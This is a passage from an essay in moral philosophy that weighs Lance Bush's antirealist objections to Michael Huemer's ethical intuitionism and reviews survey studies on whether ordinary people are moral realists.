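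The charge of unintelligibility is the one that affects Huemer. Bush made it against non-naturalists in general in the Clearer Thinking interview, and he had earlier named Huemer as one of them. He imagines asking a non-naturalist what it means for murder to be wrong as a matter of stance-independent fact.

1. It means that you shouldn't murder anyone, whether or not murder would serve your goals.
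2. "You shouldn't" means that you have a reason not to.
3. "You have a reason" means that some fact, such as that your victim would die, counts in favour of not doing it.
4. "Counts in favour" means that the fact is a reason.

Bush says that someone who doesn't already understand one of these phrases has no way to learn what it means. He can explain his own use of "reason". If he gets a glass of water because he is thirsty, his reason is the relation between something he wants and a way of getting it. He finds it strange to say that the heat of a stove, by itself, gives him a reason to pull his hand away. He pulls it away because it hurts and he doesn't want to be hurt. A creature that liked fire and had an interest in touching the stove wouldn't pull its hand away, and Bush thinks it makes no sense to say that it should.

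Bush calls his position quietism. He thinks the notion of a stance-independent normative fact is confused. In his view, the question of whether there are any such facts goes away once we are clear about our words, as does the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there. This view has no obvious place among Huemer's five positions. Bush rejects non-cognitivism, error theory and relativism as general accounts of what moral claims mean, because he doubts that all such claims mean the same thing.

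### The reply from basic concepts

According to Bush, realists usually reply that the concept of a reason is basic and can't be defined in simpler terms. They add that Bush must accept some basic concepts himself. That much is right, because every definition uses other words, and if every word needed a definition, we could never finish explaining anything. Derek Parfit, another non-naturalist, thought that we can explain the concept of a reason only by getting people to think thoughts that involve it, such as the thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony.

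Bush answers that anyone could defend any word in the same way. Suppose some realists have a real concept that they can't define, and others have a circle of empty words defined in terms of one another. Bush doesn't know how we could tell the two groups apart, and he says realists have no account of it either.

A woman blind from birth can't learn from a definition what red looks like, but she can find out that the word means something to other people. She could give the same hundred cards to two sighted people separately and see whether they pick out the same ones as red. Realists might largely agree with each other on a similar test, since most of them would say that we have a reason to avoid agony. But antirealists dislike agony too and would sort most of the cases the same way, so the agreement doesn't show that realists are detecting anything beyond what people care about.

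A more useful test would separate people's reasons from their desires, and *Morality is objective* has several such cases. In one, a person wants to eat a car, knowing that it will be painful and give no enjoyment. This looks foolish, but perhaps only because we assume that the person, like everyone else, wants to avoid pain. Someone who didn't mind the pain would be much closer to Bush's creature that likes fire, and their desire to eat the car would be less obviously foolish.

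Another of the blogger's cases is harder for Bush. A four-year-old wants a triangular cookie and is willing to suffer great agony later to get it. The child doesn't yet care about the agony, but already seems to have a reason to avoid it. Bush could reasonably reply that the reason comes from what the child will want later, or that we are expressing our own concern for the child. But a reader who still thinks the child is making a mistake, regardless of what anyone wants, has probably understood what Huemer means by a reason.

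The realist's reply therefore doesn't give Bush the explanation he asked for, though the examples may help some people. But Bush concedes that a term can be meaningful even if he doesn't understand it. If nobody can tell a basic concept from nonsense, we can't conclude that this one is nonsense. Bush also seems to understand the realist's claim fairly well. He can say what sort of intuition would suggest realism, and he knows that his own account of reasons leaves out what non-naturalists want. It seems more likely that the claim means something but realists can't say much about what would make it true. Their difficulty is a reason to doubt the claim, but it belongs under "false" in the trilemma rather than "unintelligible".

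Schroeder makes a related complaint that doesn't depend on doubts about meaning. He thinks intuitionism combined with irreducible moral facts is mostly a list of things that can't be explained, including how our words come to refer to moral facts and why an act's being an intentional killing makes it wrong. He allows that the view may still be true, since perhaps these things have no explanation.

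### Does nothing matter without moral facts?

Near the end of the book, Huemer writes that "anti-realism really boils down to the view that nothing matters". He thinks antirealist theories undermine our moral beliefs, our motivation and even our sense that life has meaning, though he acknowledges that most antirealists would deny it. Zhao (2020), in *Meaning, Moral Realism, and the Importance of Morality*, quotes Parfit making a similar claim, that without objective moral truths "nothing would matter". Huemer's book also argues against people who reduce moral facts to other facts, and Schroeder objects on their behalf that they are offering a theory of what mattering is, not denying that things matter.

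Bush goes further than Schroeder in rejecting moral facts, but plenty still matters to him. In a forum comment, he wrote that he wants his daughter to have a happy life long after he is dead, and that he would sacrifice his own welfare for this although he would never experience the result. He says the pleasure of knowing he had helped wouldn't be his reason. He also wrote that he has no desire to do whatever is stance-independently moral, and that he expects such facts wouldn't move him if there were any, though he could be wrong about himself. He was answering another forum user who doubted that antirealists could have such concerns, not Huemer.

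These remarks are a good answer, at least in Bush's case, to the prediction that antirealists will stop caring about things. Huemer could reply that the daughter's happiness matters *to Bush*, which is different from simply mattering. Bush would say that he doesn't know what simply mattering is. "Nothing matters" sounds alarming because we take it to mean that nobody has anything to care about, and antirealism doesn't imply that. If the phrase means only that nothing has irreducible importance, most antirealists will accept it without much distress.

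The philosopher Max Khan Hayward thinks non-naturalists are the ones who have a problem with caring. A non-naturalist has to allow that you could know every natural fact about your partner and your relationship and still be wrong that your partner matters. Hayward considers this conditional attitude to your partner a moral betrayal. That seems too harsh, since you can admit in a seminar that you might be mistaken and go on loving someone just as much. Chappell's *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* answers a different objection, that it would make no sense to care about non-natural properties cut off from the causal world. He argues that this objection misunderstands the role of those properties in the theory. A non-naturalist can care about a daughter because of what she is like and how her life goes, without caring about an extra property that her happiness has.

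None of this settles whether there are irreducible moral facts. Antirealism could be true even if believing it made everyone miserable and selfish. Bush's indifference to stance-independent moral facts doesn't show that there aren't any either, and he says in the Clearer Thinking interview that it would be silly to argue that way. Huemer's view allows for people who aren't moved by moral facts, since it makes moral reasons independent of desire. Bush's indifference would be evidence against moral facts only if they had to motivate every rational person who recognised them, and Huemer's answer to the nihilist allows him to deny that they must.

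## Whether ordinary people share the realist intuition

Many realists argue that morality seems objective to ordinary people, so we should take it to be objective until someone shows otherwise. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, call this the presumptive argument and list Huemer and McNaughton among the philosophers who use it. If ordinary people do experience morality as objective, the antirealist has to explain why it seems that way when it isn't. The antirealist has much less to explain if ordinary people don't experience it this way, since the realist intuition may then belong mainly to some philosophers.

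Huemer denies that he relies on popular opinion. In 2021 he replied to Bush, "I did not say most people are moral realists". But he does say that we can check our intuitions by asking whether other people share them, and his argument against non-cognitivism depends on what moral sentences mean.

### The evidence from moral language

In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Huemer argues that moral sentences behave like statements of fact. We can say "I believe taxation is wrong" or "I wonder whether abortion is wrong", but not "I believe hurray for the Dodgers" or "I wonder whether please pass the salt". This is because we can only believe or wonder about something that could be true or false, which a cheer or a request can't be. If "taxation is wrong" were just a way of booing taxation, it shouldn't fit into these sentences either.

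Non-cognitivists have developed special accounts of some of these cases, especially sentences with "if". Huemer objects that they need an account of every phrase that can contain a statement. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if all of these phrases had a second meaning that allowed them to contain moral sentences but not cheers or requests.

The economist Bryan Caplan agrees with Huemer that non-cognitivism is false, but he wrote on Econlib that the linguistic evidence is weaker than Huemer thinks, because people often phrase cheers as statements. "Dodgers rule!" has the grammar of a claim, yet it means almost the same as "Yay for the Dodgers!" Caplan puts more weight on introspection. Many people treat ethics as a team sport, he says, but hardly anyone admits it, because almost everyone thinks moral reasoning is supposed to be a search for truth.

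Huemer replies that "the Dodgers rule" probably means something like "the Dodgers are extremely good", which is a claim even if a fan makes it only to show loyalty. Similarly, "Barack Obama is a Muslim" is still a claim when someone says it only to show hostility to the Democrats. Huemer's reply seems right, because what a sentence means is separate from why somebody says it.

Bush joined this discussion in the comments, and here Huemer did answer him in writing. Bush had complained that Huemer was doing psychology "with a sample size of one" by consulting his own sense of how people talk. Huemer asked whether he needed a scientific study to find out that "John thinks that ouch" makes no sense. In a comment under Huemer's reply, Bush agreed that he didn't, but he thinks such examples tell us little about what people are doing when they make moral remarks in real life. If Alex plans to take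 a cheat sheet into an exam and Sam says "That would be wrong!", Sam may just mean "Don't do that!" Bush argues that philosophers miss this because they think calmly about "murder is wrong" while other people are reacting to the murder of a neighbour.

Bush may be right about Sam, but a remark can function as a command and still state something, as "The door is open" does when you say it to someone who has just let the cold in. Bush isn't a non-cognitivist, and his more important point, made almost in passing, is that Huemer's sentences are also consistent with subjectivism and error theory. "I believe this soup is delicious" makes sense even though whether soup is delicious depends on people's tastes. So does "I wonder whether it's illegal to park here", even though the answer depends on what some authority decided. Huemer's examples are therefore good evidence that moral sentences state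 something, but they don't show that speakers mean to state a stance-independent fact.

This is a problem for anyone who concludes from the evidence that ordinary people are realists, but not for Huemer, who uses it only to eliminate non-cognitivism. Bush later explained that he had aimed this part of his criticism at Caplan, and apologised for not making that clearer. Bush criticises Huemer by name for presuming to know, without data, that people speak as though moral claims were true or false. He also complained that he had yet to see Huemer or any other realist respond convincingly to the research on what people think.

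### What the surveys found

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked 50 Princeton undergraduates whether each of 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste was true, false or an opinion. They then picked a few statements that each student felt strongly about, told the student that somebody else had disagreed, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was mistaken.

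Goodwin and Darley called an answer fully objective if the student treated the statement as true or false and thought that one of the two people must be mistaken. Half of the 100 answers about ethics were fully objective. In a second experiment, with 76 students, they asked whether there could be a correct answer instead of whether the statement was true, and the share rose to 70% (107 out of 152). Answers depended heavily on the issue. In the second experiment, 83% thought there could be a correct answer about whether robbing a bank is wrong, but only 17% thought so about assisted death. In two later studies, reported in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), people also treated ethical statements as almost as objective as physical facts, though younger people did so less.

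The questions behind these results don't distinguish realism from all of its rivals, so answers that seem to favor realism may not. A relativist who thinks an act is wrong if most people in their culture believe it is would still say that when two Americans disagree about robbing banks, one of them is mistaken. This test would count that relativist as a realist. Using only statements the students felt strongly about probably raised the figures too, since students who agreed more strongly with an ethical statement tended to treat it as more objective.

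Pölzler and Wright tried to fix such problems. They explained the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality, tested whether people had understood it, and then offered a fuller range of answers. They surveyed 172 people in the United States, 98 from Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs and 74 from the College of Charleston. They excluded 55 for rushing, failing checks or copying explanations from the internet, which left 117. In one task, participants chose among six accounts of what someone is doing when they call an action right or wrong.

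| Account of moral claims | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| They state facts that hold whatever anyone thinks | 20% |
| They state facts that depend on God's will | 12% |
| They state facts that depend on what most people in the speaker's culture think | 27% |
| They state facts that depend on what the individual thinks | 7% |
| They are meant to state facts, but there are no such facts | 4% |
| They only express feelings or attitudes | 30% |

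Pölzler and Wright count the answer about God as a form of realism, which gives 32% for realism on this task. Huemer regards facts that depend on God's will as mind-dependent, so by his standard 20% chose realism. Across all the general tasks on which realism was a separate option, 77% of answers were antirealist. For ten particular statements, on matters such as abortion and the death penalty, 89% were. Fifty-nine people were consistently antirealist, and nobody was consistently realist. This study is the source of the claim, common in online debates about realism, that about 75% of people prefer antirealism once someone explains the options.

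One result helps Huemer. When Pölzler and Wright asked participants directly whether moral sentences can be true or false, 73% said yes. Most participants therefore agreed with Huemer against the non-cognitivists, but disagreed with him about what makes moral sentences true.

The scoring explains a good part of the difference from the earlier work. Pölzler and Wright rescored their data on the particular statements the way earlier studies had, counting as a realist anyone who said that when two people from the same culture disagree, one of them must be wrong. The share of realists rose from 11% to 40%.

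The sample is a poor guide to people in general. The participants were American, 86% were white, and their average age was about 30. Pölzler and Wright had also excluded the people who did worst on the checks. Most tasks offered four antirealist answers and only two realist ones, so careless answers would have tended to look antirealist. The ten statements also left out murder and rape, which people might be more inclined to be realist about. Bush himself says that we have nothing close to the cross-cultural research we would need to know what most people think.

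A realist could also object that surveys miss what matters, which is what people take for granted when they argue. The realist David Brink, for instance, wrote that he wasn't predicting the result of a Gallup poll. People talk about moral mistakes and moral progress, which suggests that there is something to be mistaken about. But *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, a 2024 study, found that people mostly don't believe in objective moral progress or error. They saw about as much objectivity there as in social conventions and personal preferences, and less than in science. The result was the same for a sample of philosophers and philosophy students. This is odd if most academic philosophers are realists, and it raises the question of whether such surveys measure what they are meant to.

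### Do people understand the questions?

Bush mostly studies whether people who aren't philosophers are moral realists, and his main conclusion is that we can't tell from the surveys. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020), Bush and David Moss argue that most participants don't interpret the questions as being about metaethics. Moss, who often works with Bush, has separately argued for using interviews and other qualitative methods instead of surveys.

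Bush and Moss's best evidence comes from Goodwin and Darley's own study. Goodwin and Darley had asked the students why they thought the other person disagreed with them, and excluded seven of the 102 answers for misunderstanding the disagreement. Bush and Moss reviewed 100 of the answers and judged that only 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral views, while 44% gave some other explanation and 15% were unclear. One student, for example, supposed that the other person was imagining extreme circumstances in which robbing a bank might be all right. A student who thinks this may say that neither person is mistaken for reasons unrelated to whether morality is objective.

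People also seem to misread the same question when it isn't about morality. In a study by the philosopher James Beebe, 45% of American participants said that two people who disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct. It is unlikely that nearly half of them think the truth about what Caesar drank is relative. They probably meant that either person might be right, since nobody knows.

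Bush and Moss then asked 57 American adults what it means to say that moral truth is objective. Bush judged that three answers clearly expressed the idea that truth doesn't depend on anyone's mind, and Moss judged that none did. About 40% gave an answer closer to the opposite, such as that everyone has different views about what is moral. This is strong evidence against relying on surveys that use the word "objective" without explaining it. It is weaker evidence about what people think, because you can have an intuition without being able to define the philosopher's word for it. Bush and Moss also classified the answers strictly. Bush at first accepted "it means it's a fact, not an opinion", but he and Moss note that relativists believe in moral facts too.

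Pölzler and Wright's explanations and checks were meant to prevent this kind of confusion, and they partly succeeded. Almost everyone could explain the difference between a moral and a metaethical sentence, but only 35% of the students sorted all 14 test sentences correctly on the first try. Bush and Moss also worry that researchers who train people first may be measuring what people would think after a short philosophy lesson, not what they thought before it. Pölzler and Wright answer that without some reflection people may have no definite intuitions about the matter, which is very close to Bush's own view.

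In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bush credits the philosopher Michael Gill with the idea that people may sometimes talk like realists, sometimes like antirealists, and sometimes without being committed to either view. The idea is also the subject of Bush's 2023 doctoral thesis at Cornell, *Schrödinger's Categories: The Indeterminacy of Folk Metaethics*. Gill's idea is plausible, since people can condemn a murder without having any view on what makes it wrong, just as they can add up a restaurant bill without deciding whether numbers exist independently of human minds.

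People may also have practical reasons for answering as they do. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), which Bush co-authored, suggests that calling a moral question relative is a way to show that you tolerate disagreement. In its studies, people saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic, and objectivists as more morally serious. Participants also answered differently when asked to respond in the way that would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But merely telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so we don't know how much this signaling influences ordinary survey answers.

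If Bush is right that participants misread the questions, the surveys don't show that people are realists or that they are antirealists. Pölzler and Wright suggest that antirealism may now deserve the benefit of the doubt, but Bush can't consistently accept that based on their figures. He can still reasonably say that there is no good evidence that most people are realists, but he goes too far when he tells Huemer that surveys in which many participants favoured non-cognitivism are at least some evidence against Huemer's view of moral language. If most participants didn't understand what they were choosing, such evidence is worth very little.

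### Does it matter what most people think?

Huemer replies that his argument is about what is true, not what most people believe. He is right that no survey could settle whether there are irreducible moral facts. Another commenter on Econlib, Alexander Davis, pointed out that scientific realism wouldn't become false if everyone came to see science as a mere exercise of power.

But a realist who gives this reply has to give up the presumptive argument, because they can't say that moral truth doesn't depend on a vote and also that antirealists bear the burden of proof because most people favor realism. Bush mentions a paper arguing that realism needn't make any claim about what ordinary moral language means, though he isn't sure he is convinced. Surveys wouldn't count against a realist who took this position, but that realist would have to argue for moral facts without appealing to common sense.

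Huemer can't dismiss ordinary people's views entirely, because he needs to refute non-cognitivism, which he himself describes as a theory of what moral sentences mean. The evidence we have mostly supports him on that point. He also has less to lose than many realists if the public turns out to be confused. When Bush wrote that people in the early studies had mixed and inconsistent standards, Huemer answered that he had said nearly the same in the preface to *Ethical Intuitionism*. But he can't claim that other people have confirmed his intuition that wrongness is independent of all our attitudes. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people can think so without being realists, as Bush does.
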